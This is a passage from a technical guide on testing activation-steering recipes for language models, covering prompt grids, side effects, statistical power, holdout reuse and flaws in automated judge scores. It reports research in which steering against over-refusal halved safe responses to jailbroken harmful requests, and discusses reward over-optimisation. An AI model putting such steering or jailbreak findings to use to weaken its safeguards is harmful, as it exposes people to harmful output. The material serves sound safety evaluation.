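| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 43% |

Difference-of-means steering produced the concept as well in the other languages as in English, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A team that checked only the concept score would miss the added damage. Of the 13 methods reported for this model, 11 lost more relevance outside English and nine lost more fluency. FLAS is an exception because its concept gain fell by more than half outside English.

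These figures average four languages, so results in one could be much worse than in the others. The judge could also score damaged Korean lower than equally damaged English, and comparing with the unsteered model wouldn't remove that difference. A team that needs a recipe to work in Korean should test it in Korean, with someone who reads the language.

**Number of turns.** *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* tests steering in 20-turn conversations. The authors ran 30 conversations per method, using six opening prompts for each of five concepts, and steered Qwen3-8B throughout. They chose the settings on the first turn only. The later turns followed a fixed script of follow-up questions that made sense for any subject. The table gives the percentage of replies rated at least 1 out of 2, averaged over the first three turns and over the last three.

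| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition (a difference of means) | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| CCS, the paper's own method | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

With contrastive activation addition, the model kept mentioning the concept but fell into loops of repeated text. Such errors can build up because the model's earlier replies remain in the conversation, along with stored results of the computations that steering altered. With prompting, the text stayed fluent but the concept faded.

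CCS and prompting performed almost equally at the start, so a single-turn test could not have shown the later gap between them. The size of that gap is less certain, because it comes from 30 conversations with one model in a paper that introduces the winning method. Fluency also fell with CCS, which is enough reason to include late turns if people will have long conversations with the steered model.

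**Topic.** The same paper's experiment with lopsided construction prompts shows why topic matters. Removing the over-represented topic's direction from the simple vector raised its score from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 it had with the natural mix. This suggests that the unwanted topic caused nearly all of the damage. The damage showed up in the evaluation because the test instructions weren't restricted to that topic. If they had been, a vector that pulled every answer towards the topic might have looked harmless.

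Some genres of prompt bring out a behaviour without any steering. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 behaviours on academic multiple-choice questions, asking the models to write out their reasoning. Without steering, the answers scored 4.9 out of 5 for a professional tone but only 1.0 for humour. The score for professional tone can barely rise, so these questions reveal little about whether a "be professional" recipe works, however many of them a team uses.

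The behaviour scores in that study clustered at 1 and 5. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that steering usually either works completely or fails completely. The clustering is weak evidence for this, because some behaviours already scored near 5 and others near 1 before steering.

An earlier pilot experiment with the same steering tool had a better mix of prompts. It tested ten behaviours, such as being funny or technical, with 30 prompts each. Twenty were general prompts on subjects from quantum computers to handling rejection, five suited the behaviour, and five made it difficult. The design is easy to copy, but it doesn't vary the language or the number of turns, and five prompts can only reveal a very large failure.

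None of these experiments varied prompt length by itself. It is in the grid as a precaution, and a team with little time could reasonably drop it if nearly all its users write short prompts.

### Off-target prompts

A recipe can work on every prompt in the grid and still damage something else. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide the possible damage into three kinds. Steering might harm general abilities such as fluency and arithmetic, change a behaviour closely related to the target, or leave that related behaviour intact on ordinary prompts but weaken it on unusual or hostile ones.

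They studied over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested five steering methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters, aiming to make the models answer these requests while still refusing harmful ones.

They built the vectors from 256 training examples, which for most methods included refusals of harmful requests so that the vector would preserve those refusals. They used 100 validation examples to choose the steering position and strength that maximised the rate of answers to harmless requests minus the rate of answers to harmful ones. Each test used 500 prompts except the jailbreak test, which used 2,500, made by putting each of 25 jailbreak texts (texts designed to get round a model's safeguards) before each of 100 harmful requests.

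Here are the results for difference-of-means steering on Llama-3.1-8B. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether responses to harmful requests were safe.

| Test prompts | What the score measures | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming, same source as the construction prompts | Answered | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Harmless but alarming, different source | Answered | 0.43 | 0.58 |
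| General-knowledge questions | Correct | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Maths problems | Correct | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Harmful requests | Safe response | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Harmful requests with a jailbreak | Safe response | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The share of safe responses fell by half, as the last row shows. On the first five rows alone, the recipe looks like a success with a small drawback. Goyal and Daumé report that the changes in general knowledge and maths were not statistically significant for this method.

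The plain harmful requests in this test were worded differently from the ones used to build and tune the vectors, but came from the same dataset. The recipe still worked on them, with safety changing by between −0.10 and +0.05. The jailbreaks were a new situation, and safety under them fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by between 0.05 and 0.30.

In a plot of the activations, harmful requests with a jailbreak lie close to harmless requests. This may be why a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also affects the disguised harmful ones. The plot compresses thousands of dimensions into two, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

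Steering does not always preserve general abilities as well as it did here. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a short description such as "be funny" into edits to sparse-autoencoder features. They used 171 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, taking three from each of its 57 subjects. With 14 behaviours and four conditions, each model gave 9,576 answers.

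For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 64.1% without steering, 66.2% when the prompt asked for the behaviour and 46.3% with Auto Steer. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 85.5%, 86.9% and 73.4%. An answer without the required answer tag counted as wrong, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from broken formatting instead of lost knowledge, though either would be a failure for most users.

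Losses varied widely around the average. On the smaller model, steering towards "concise" left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering towards "educational" reduced it to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions. So a team can't assume a steering method is safe for its own recipe just because it did little damage in someone else's.

It is worth checking several abilities because steering can harm one more than another. Yang and colleagues measured 11 side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance, general knowledge, maths, social bias and refusals. Methods that did little damage on one measure often did more on another, particularly with the smaller of the two models they tested. False refusals had almost no relation to the other measures.

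They also averaged the 11 changes and compared the average with concept expression. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. This held in nearly all of a million random reweightings of the side effects, though less reliably when a few measures received most of the weight. The off-target comparison should therefore include a plain prompt that asks for the same behaviour, as well as the unsteered model. If the prompt produces the behaviour with smaller side effects, there may be no reason to promote a steering recipe.

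### Real, public and model-written prompts

Real user prompts are the best guide to the common groups, because they contain typing errors, missing context and odd requests that people rarely think to invent. The team needs permission to use them and must carefully remove personal details. Real prompts also include few examples of rare situations. If 1% of customers write in Spanish, a random sample of 200 prompts will contain about two in Spanish, so the team has to sample that group separately.

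Another drawback of logged conversations is that the user's second message responds to what the old model wrote, so it may make no sense after the steered model's reply. The scripted follow-ups in the 20-turn test avoid this because they suit any subject, but they are less natural than real conversation.

Public prompt sets avoid most privacy problems and make results comparable with published ones. AxBench, SteerScope and several other steering studies take their test prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions for chat models. AlpacaEval suits a general-purpose recipe reasonably well, but it won't contain the file-storage company's system prompt or its customers' invoices. Public benchmarks work better for the off-target prompts, because general knowledge and arithmetic don't depend much on the product.

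Models can quickly write prompts for any empty cell in the grid, but these prompts may resemble each other, as the 55 prompts from five seeds did. A single request for 100 prompts will probably produce many versions of a few ideas. It is safer to write many different seeds by hand, generate only a few prompts from each, treat the prompts from each seed as a family, and have someone delete any prompt that no user would plausibly send.

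For most recipes, it makes sense to use real prompts for the common groups, public benchmarks for the off-target checks, and model-written prompts only where the other two leave gaps. Recording each prompt's source makes it possible to check later whether the recipe does well only on the model-written ones.

### Reporting results by group

An overall average can go up while one group fails. Suppose the company's current default scores 1.1 in each of the ten groups in the grid. A candidate scores 1.3 in nine groups and 0.1 in the remaining group, tenth turns. Its average is (9 × 1.3 + 0.1) / 10 = 1.18, so it beats the default even though it makes long conversations almost unusable.

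Weighting the groups by how often they occur can hide the failure even more. If tenth turns make up 5% of use, the candidate's weighted average is 0.95 × 1.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.24. That figure fairly describes the average reply, but it isn't enough reason to promote the recipe.

The same thing can happen with Goyal and Daumé's results. In a hypothetical safety test with 450 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks, using the scores in their table, the overall share of safe responses would fall from 0.93 to 0.86, which a hurried team might accept. With equal numbers of each, the share for the same model would fall from 0.76 to 0.60.

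Composite scores have this problem too. With 11 side effects, an average loss of 0.05 could mean that every measure fell by 5% of its range, or that one fell by 55% of its range and the other ten didn't change.

The report on a recipe should therefore give each group its own row, with scores for the unsteered model, the current default and the candidate on the same prompts. Concept, instruction and fluency scores need separate columns, because a combined score would make it hard to see the damage that difference-of-means steering did outside English.

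Even a group's average can hide prompts that steering makes worse. If steering raises the score by 2 on 55% of a group's prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 45%, the group still shows an average gain of 0.65. Tan and colleagues' results make this a practical concern, so each row should also give the share of prompts on which the candidate did worse than the unsteered model.

With many groups, one will look bad by chance. If ten groups are equally good and equally noisy, the lowest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors below the true value. This is selection bias in reverse, and the remedy is again to write fresh prompts for the lowest-scoring group and score the frozen recipe on them. If the group still does badly, the problem is probably real. The team can then change the recipe and test it again, or promote it only for the uses in which it works.

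## Deciding how many prompts to hold out and how often to use them

How many held-out prompts a team needs depends on how small a difference it wants to detect and how much the scores vary. The easiest way to reduce that variation is to score the old and new recipes on the same prompts.

### Comparing recipes on the same prompts

If the current default and a candidate answer different prompts, one may score higher only because its prompts were easier. If both answer the same prompts, the effect of prompt difficulty mostly cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. Here is a made-up example with five prompts.

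| Prompt | Default | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.30 |

The standard error of an average is roughly how far the average typically falls from the true value by chance. If the two columns came from different prompts, the standard error of the 0.30 gain would be 0.55. It is 0.20 when calculated from the last column. Five prompts are too few in either case, but using the last column gives a much more precise estimate of the gain.

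Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions. The same arithmetic gives the number of prompts to hold out. Let d be the candidate's score minus the default's score on one prompt. With the same σ and ρ as in the formula for selection bias,

variance of d = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1−ρ)

and the average of d over n prompts has a standard error of √(2σ²(1−ρ)/n).

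A 5% two-sided test declares a difference when the average of d is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the recipes are equally good, that happens 5% of the time. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For 80% power, the true difference δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off, because a normally distributed value exceeds a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. So δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and solving for n gives

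n ≈ 7.85 × 2σ²(1−ρ) / δ²

With the earlier illustrative values, σ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the variance of d is 0.64, and detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes about 500 prompts. If the team uses different prompts for each recipe, the scores are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and it needs about 1,000 prompts per recipe, or 2,000 in all.

| True difference | Different prompts, number for each recipe | Same prompts, ρ = 0.5 | Same prompts, ρ = 0.9 |
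|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 125 | 25 |

A team can avoid guessing σ and ρ by running both recipes on the selection prompts, calculating the variance of the differences and using that in place of 0.64.

Before scoring anything, the team should set δ by judging how large a gain would make a switch worthwhile. A gain of 0.1 would be large for difference-of-means steering, which averaged 0.239 on AxBench. For a recipe that already scores 1.3, the same gain might not justify changing the default.

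A set that is large enough overall can still have too few prompts in each group. If the file-storage company spreads 500 prompts evenly over ten groups, each group has 50, and the smallest difference the company can reliably detect within a group is about 0.32. Fifty prompts are enough to catch a drop as large as the earlier one from 1.1 to 0.1 on tenth turns, which about ten prompts would probably reveal. To detect a moderate decline in Spanish, the company would need more Spanish prompts.

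### What counts as one prompt

Four answers to each of 100 prompts don't amount to 400 independent samples, even though a model at a temperature of 1.0 gives a different answer each time it gets the same prompt. If a prompt happens to suit the candidate, all four answers to it will tend to benefit.

Miller separates the variance of the scores into variation between prompts and chance variation between answers to the same prompt. Extra answers per prompt reduce only the second part. Suppose each part accounts for half of the variance of 0.64. With one answer to each of 100 prompts, the standard error is √(0.64/100) = 0.08. With four answers each, it is √((0.32 + 0.32/4)/100) = 0.063. Treating those 400 answers as if they came from 400 different prompts would give 0.04, which is much too small.

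Extra answers per prompt still help when suitable prompts are scarce. In one of Miller's worked examples, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten on a 198-question test reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The correct procedure is to average each prompt's answers and then calculate the standard error across prompts.

Lowering the temperature also makes the answers vary less, but Miller advises against lowering it for that reason. Doing so changes the behaviour under test (and, in steering, the recipe itself), and it can make the scores more variable. For example, if a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, greedy decoding makes every question a certain success or a certain failure, which triples the variance between questions.

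Prompts from one family have the same problem as repeated answers. If a candidate handles one invoice template badly, it will probably handle the other versions badly too. Pairing doesn't solve this because it removes only the difficulty that both recipes share.

A clustered standard error takes the families into account. The calculation goes like this:

1. Subtract the overall average difference from each prompt's difference.
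2. Add up the results within each family.
3. Square each family's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

If the differences within a family are positively correlated, the family totals are large and so is the standard error. If they are uncorrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

The correction can be large. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A ratio of 3 means the questions give only as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would.

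A simpler formula for planning uses m, the number of prompts in each family, and r, the correlation between the differences within a family. The variance of the average is 1 + (m−1)r times as large as it would be for independent prompts. If r is 0.3 for the 55 writing tasks, which come from five seeds with 11 tasks each, the variance is 4 times as large, so the 55 tasks give about as much precision as 14 independent ones.

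The bootstrap estimates a margin of error by simulation. A program draws families at random from the held-out set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has drawn as many as the set contains. Some families appear more than once and others not at all. The program calculates the average difference for this new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It has to draw whole families and keep each prompt's two scores together, or it will repeat the mistakes described above.

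Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions. It is more useful for complicated quantities, such as the share of the English gain that a method keeps in other languages. But it can't make up for having too few families, because resampling five families can produce only 126 different sets, all made from the same five seeds.

The range also covers only the variation that the resampling includes. In a benchmark like SteerScope, resampling the concepts would show how much a method's average depends on which concepts are in the benchmark. The resulting range includes chance variation in generating and judging each answer, but doesn't show how much that variation contributes. The range leaves out anything common to all the concepts, such as a judge's consistent preference, or the effect of a single training run when a method uses one network for every concept.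 Researchers have to repeat the training or use a second judge to see those effects.

Yang and colleagues separately measure one related source of variation by rebuilding each method from different training subsets, as in the earlier test for overfitting. This variation matters to someone choosing a steering method, but a team promoting one frozen vector can mostly ignore it, because the team won't use the vectors built from other subsets.

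### Rare failures

An average is a poor measure of rare but serious failures, such as an answer that omits the warning that a step will delete the customer's files. Even when a team has seen no such failures, it needs to know how common they could be.

If the recipe fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

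| Prompts with no failures | Failure rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 50 | up to 6% |
| 100 | up to 3% |
| 400 | up to 0.75% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

If the company's assistant sends 10,000 replies a day, a failure rate of 0.75% means 75 bad replies a day. A single failure in 50 prompts raises the highest plausible failure rate to about 9%.

The rule applies to each group of prompts separately. If ten groups of 50 prompts produce no failures, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, provided the mix of prompts matches actual use, but the rate within any one group could be as high as 6%.

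The rule also needs independent prompts. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 jailbreak prompts contain only 25 different jailbreak texts, so n is 25 when estimating how often a new jailbreak text would work. Even if a model stayed safe on all 2,500 prompts, as many as 12% of similar texts might still succeed. Using 2,500 as n would wrongly put that limit at 0.12%.

### Looking at the held-out results more than once

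These calculations assume that the held-out prompts had no influence on the recipe. If the team reduces the steering strength because of a low score on tenth turns, the held-out prompts become selection prompts. The same happens if the team reads the held-out outputs and changes the recipe as a result.

Small changes can add up to a large false gain. Suppose a team tries ten useless tweaks one after another, testing each on the same 100 prompts and keeping it if the average score rises. If the scores before and after each tweak correlate at 0.9, the average moves up or down by chance with a standard error of about 0.036. Keeping only the tweaks that raise the average adds 0.4 standard errors, or 0.014, per tweak tried, on average. After ten tweaks, the recipe looks 0.14 better than it did at the start, even though it hasn't improved.

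Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, describe how the error in held-out scores depends on the number of candidates, k, and the number of held-out prompts, n. If a team fixes all k candidates before seeing any held-out scores, the largest error grows in proportion to √(log k / n). If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n). For 100 candidates, the second expression is nearly five times the first.

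In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They used half the examples for training and held out the rest. Then they kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the held-out half because they had already used that half to choose the attributes.

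### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to let people use the held-out set only through a program that reveals very little about it. Dwork and colleagues propose such a program, called Thresholdout. In a steering project, the selection prompts would take the place of its training set, and the score would have to run from 0 to 1, so a combined score would first be divided by 2. For each recipe that the team submits, the program does the following:

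1. It calculates the recipe's average on the selection prompts and on the held-out prompts.
2. It compares the gap between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding some random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the average on the selection prompts. The team learns only that the two averages roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the held-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
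5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If we ignore the noise, the answer for a recipe that averages 0.62 on the selection prompts and 0.60 on the held-out prompts would be 0.62. For a recipe that averages 0.70 and 0.61, the answer would be near 0.61, and the team would know that the recipe had overfitted.

The method of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for limiting how much an answer reveals about any single data point. A team that can't learn much about individual held-out prompts can't fit a recipe to them. On the random data, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to the true 50% instead of 63%.

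The number of questions this method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them use up budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out that the number of bad hypotheses this method can handle grows only with the square of the set's size.

The proof requires far more data than a steering team will have. To test 20 recipes with a budget of one and be 95% sure that every answer is within 0.1 of the truth, a team would need about 1.1 million held-out prompts for the theorem's guarantee to apply. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones. A team with 500 prompts could still use the idea of revealing less, but it wouldn't have the guarantee.

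Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for machine-learning contests, where entrants repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They describe it for error rates, but it works the same way for scores:

1. Record the best score so far.
2. Score the new entry on the hidden data.
3. If it beats the best score by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step, and record it as the best.
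4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With a step of 0.1 and a best score of 0.8, an entry that scores 0.84 gets the reply 0.8, and one that scores 0.93 gets 0.9. Someone making small tweaks can't tell a lucky one from an unlucky one, so the ten-tweak procedure above gets no useful feedback until a tweak raises the score enough to change the reply.

A second version needs no fixed step and publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the paired differences. Blum and Hardt call this a heuristic and say it corresponds roughly to a 15% significance level. That threshold is reasonable for a leaderboard but too lenient for promoting a recipe.

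They tested this version against a deliberate attack in which the attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score well and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, the combined entry appeared much better than chance on a leaderboard that published precise scores, while the Ladder left only a small bias. When they re-ran 1,785 submissions from a real contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard.

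Here too, the proved limit on the error is of little use for small sets. With 500 prompts, 20 candidates and a step of 0.1, it is about 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit also assumes a single sequence of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Several people tuning recipes for the same product should therefore share one record of the best score.

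### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

Researchers have reused some test sets heavily without causing the damage that theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had tuned models on for almost ten years. They built new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

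Accuracy on the new test images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 lower for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues conclude that the drop probably came from slightly harder images rather than from overfitting through reuse of the old ones. Later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the old images, so overfitting should have made their gains shrink or disappear on the new ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models hardly changed.

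Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 contests on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and their scores on a second part decide the final ranking. In the contests scored by accuracy, an entry's two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point, even for the top entries.

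Two of the exceptions resemble the conditions of a steering project. In one contest, the scores that entrants could see were based on only 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 examples, but they came from only seven people.

Mania and colleagues suggest that reusing a held-out set does little harm when the candidates are similar. Any two of the 66 ImageNet models they compared were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A lucky draw of images tends to raise the scores of such similar models together, as a lucky draw of prompts does for neighbouring steering strengths. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among the models in large automated searches.

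Blum and Hardt give another possible reason. Researchers who care only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule without a program to enforce it.

Neither explanation should reassure a steering team. Most ImageNet researchers tuned on a set of 50,000 images, and with 500 prompts chance errors are about ten times as large. A search that varies the layer, vector and decoding settings can also produce recipes that behave very differently, and an optimiser responds to tiny score differences that a researcher would ignore. These studies also tested predictive models, mostly classifiers, while steering scores come from a judge's ratings of free text.

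Public prompt sets have two further problems. First, the model may have seen the prompts during training. This does limited harm to a comparison between two recipes for the same model, because both benefit, but it makes each score less informative on its own. Second, a team that adopts a published steering method and holds out AlpacaEval prompts may be testing the method on prompts that influenced its design.

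### A sealed set and a log of looks

The safest arrangement is for someone who isn't tuning the recipe to keep the final set of prompts and run the test, while the team works only with the selection prompts until it has a frozen candidate.

If a team uses a sealed set only once and the first candidate fails, it needs a new set to test the next one. It can safely test a few candidates on the same set if it learns only whether each one passes or fails and stops at the first pass. Since the team continues only after a failure, it could have written down in advance which candidate it would try next. The held-out prompts therefore cannot have influenced the later candidates. Dwork and colleagues use a similar argument for a second method, SparseValidate, which also returns only yes or no.

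The team still has to correct for testing several candidates, since each one could pass by luck. If it allows up to five candidates, it can divide the 5% significance level by five and test each at 1%. This replaces 7.85 with 11.7 in the formula for n, so detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 750 prompts instead of 500. The passing recipe's score will still be slightly too high on average, because recipes with lucky scores are more likely to pass.

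With a log, the team can tell later whether the held-out set was still sealed. Each entry should record which recipe they tested, what they saw and what they changed afterwards.

| Look | Recipe | What the team saw | What it did next | Status of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "Fail" | Built recipe B using the selection prompts | Sealed, four tries left |
| 2 | B | "Fail" | Built recipe C using the selection prompts | Sealed, three tries left |
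| 3 | C | Scores for each group | Lowered the strength because of the tenth-turn score | Now selection prompts |

At the third look, the team should have either kept the scores hidden or accepted that this was the set's last use. Deciding on promotion requires group scores and outputs, so the keeper of the set should release them, but only after a recipe passes or the team has used all its tries. If the team changes a recipe because of what they show, the changed recipe needs a new sealed set.

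The old prompts can join the selection prompts for the next round. Their replacements should cover the same groups but come from new families. Recht and colleagues found that a new set can be harder even when its makers carefully copy the original procedure. The team therefore has to score the current default again on the new prompts. If it compared a new candidate's score with the default's score from last year, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the recipes or from the difficulty of the prompts.

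## Finding what the automated scores miss

Held-out prompts show whether a recipe's score carries over to new prompts, but not whether the score measures the right thing. If an LLM judge gives full marks to any fluent answer that names the concept, a recipe that only adds the name to every answer will score well on the held-out prompts too.

### Overfitting to the score instead of the prompts

The earlier formula for selection bias needs one more term to include this problem. Write the score of recipe j on prompt i as

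s_ij = q_j + f_j + p_i + e_ij

where q_j is the recipe's true quality and f_j is how much flaws in the scoring favour that recipe on average. As before, p_i is how easy the prompt is and e_ij is everything else. Fresh prompts replace the lucky values of e_ij with new ones, and a larger set averages them out, but f_j stays the same.

Suppose recipe A has a true quality of 1.0 and gains nothing from flaws in the score, while recipe B has a true quality of 0.8 and gains 0.4 from those flaws. B will score about 1.2 on the held-out prompts and A about 1.0, so the team will wrongly choose B, and adding prompts will only make them more confident in that choice.

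Searching more candidates increases the risk that one of them exploits a flaw in the automated scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes a worse guide once people start optimising for it.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the classic experiment on this in language models. They took one large reward model (a network that rates answers) as the true standard and trained smaller reward models to imitate its ratings. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest rating. As they optimised harder, the smaller model's ratings kept rising, while the true standard's ratings typically rose at first and then fell. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found similar over-optimisation in training methods that use no separate reward model.

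Picking the best of 1,320 recipes is much like picking the best of n answers. Trying 14 strengths is much weaker optimisation, so a team that tunes only the strength probably faces less risk than one that trains a vector directly against a judge's ratings.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) gives an example of settings that pass on new prompts but fail on a new measure. Raj built difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. He chose each layer and strength using two-option questions, allowed only strengths that kept accuracy on three general benchmarks within a fixed limit, and then froze the settings. Across 109 distinct settings, steering raised the probability of the intended option by an average of 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on held-out ones, so selection bias was negligible.

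The limit on lost accuracy also worked fairly well. When Raj allowed a loss of up to three percentage points, 44 of 55 settings also passed on new questions from the same benchmarks. But on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that the limit didn't cover, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. That test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. The average is therefore more reliable than the result for any one setting.

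### Outputs that score better than they should

Examples make most flaws in a score easier to recognise. Suppose a recipe is meant to make the model bring up gardening, and the instruction is "How do I get a coffee stain out of a shirt?" The gardening answers below are invented.

> Rinse the stain in cold water, dab it with white vinegar and wash as usual. Gardens need regular watering in summer.

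The recipe has added a mention of the concept to an otherwise ordinary answer. On the AxBench scales, this answer could score 1 for concept, because the mention is awkward, and 2 on each of the others, for a combined score of 1.5. A recipe that added the same sentence to every answer could average 1.5, well above the average for either difference-of-means steering or prompting on AxBench. Reviewers would catch this by looking for sentences that recur in answers to unrelated prompts.

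A single overall rating can have the opposite problem and be high even when the answer has no gardening in it. Wu and colleagues guard against this by scoring the concept separately.

> Rinse the stain in cold water. Healthy soil makes a healthy garden. Blot it with a towel. Healthy soil makes a healthy garden.

A judge normally gives an obvious loop a fluency score of 0, but it can miss milder repetition, especially when the repetition builds up over several turns. Herbster and colleagues rated coherence separately from the target trait, both from 0 to 100, and kept only settings with at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-behaved model. They also measured repetition directly, as the share of sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn and the share of short word sequences that had already appeared.

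In five-turn conversations that tested honesty, uniform addition kept its coherence score close to that of the honest, unsteered model, but direct measures showed that it produced more repetition than the other two steering methods. Repetition rises in any long conversation, so the comparison has to include the unsteered model. Many steering evaluations don't score coherence. Herbster and colleagues point to one benchmark that covers 17 safety datasets but doesn't check whether the steered text makes sense.

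> I won't go into gardening, but cold water should get the stain out.

A program that searches for the word "gardening" would count this as a success. It would also miss an answer about seedlings and compost unless someone had put those words on its list. Keyword matching is especially risky for refusals. In one of Raj's examples, a user asks how to avoid paying taxes. The steered model opens with "I can't provide information on that" and then lists ways to reduce a tax bill. A search for "I can't" would record a refusal. (Raj picked the example for its contrast, so it isn't typical.)

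> Rinse it in cold water, then let the shirt dry outside, perhaps next to your tomato plants.

If every answer mentions tomatoes, scores for single answers can't reveal the problem, because each answer may be fine on its own. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for concepts with many instances, such as animals, countries and vehicles. Its concept score checks whether an output mentions any animal, for example. The paper also examines whether the outputs cover varied animals or only a narrow group, such as mammals.

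Their comparison of ten methods suggests that steering with a single direction makes the problem worse. Methods that represented a concept as a region of activation space, centred on the average activation for that concept, covered more of its instances. None of the ten consistently beat prompting. A team can run a rough version of this check by listing the instance each answer mentions and counting how often the most common one appears. A high count is fine if the recipe is meant to mention the same thing every time, such as the Eiffel Tower.

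> Start by rinsing the shirt under cold water, as you would rinse soil off freshly picked carrots. Then mix one tablespoon of

When a token limit cuts off an answer that opens well, the judge can't tell whether the model was about to finish the advice or fall into a loop. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) limited written answers to 64 tokens, and over 97% of the outputs from each of its two models reached the limit. That may be enough text to see whether a model corrects a user's false claim straight away, but not to judge the rest of the answer. The limit should be high enough for the unsteered model to finish nearly every time, and the results should include the share of answers that reached it.

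### Multiple-choice gains and written answers

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of these problems. The evaluator reads the probabilities that the model gives to the answer letters, which takes little compute and needs no judge. But people usually promote a recipe to change what the model writes, and a gain on a multiple-choice test may not carry over to its writing.

One reason is that the vector may represent the letter instead of its meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". It then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while a vector that represents C will keep favouring C.

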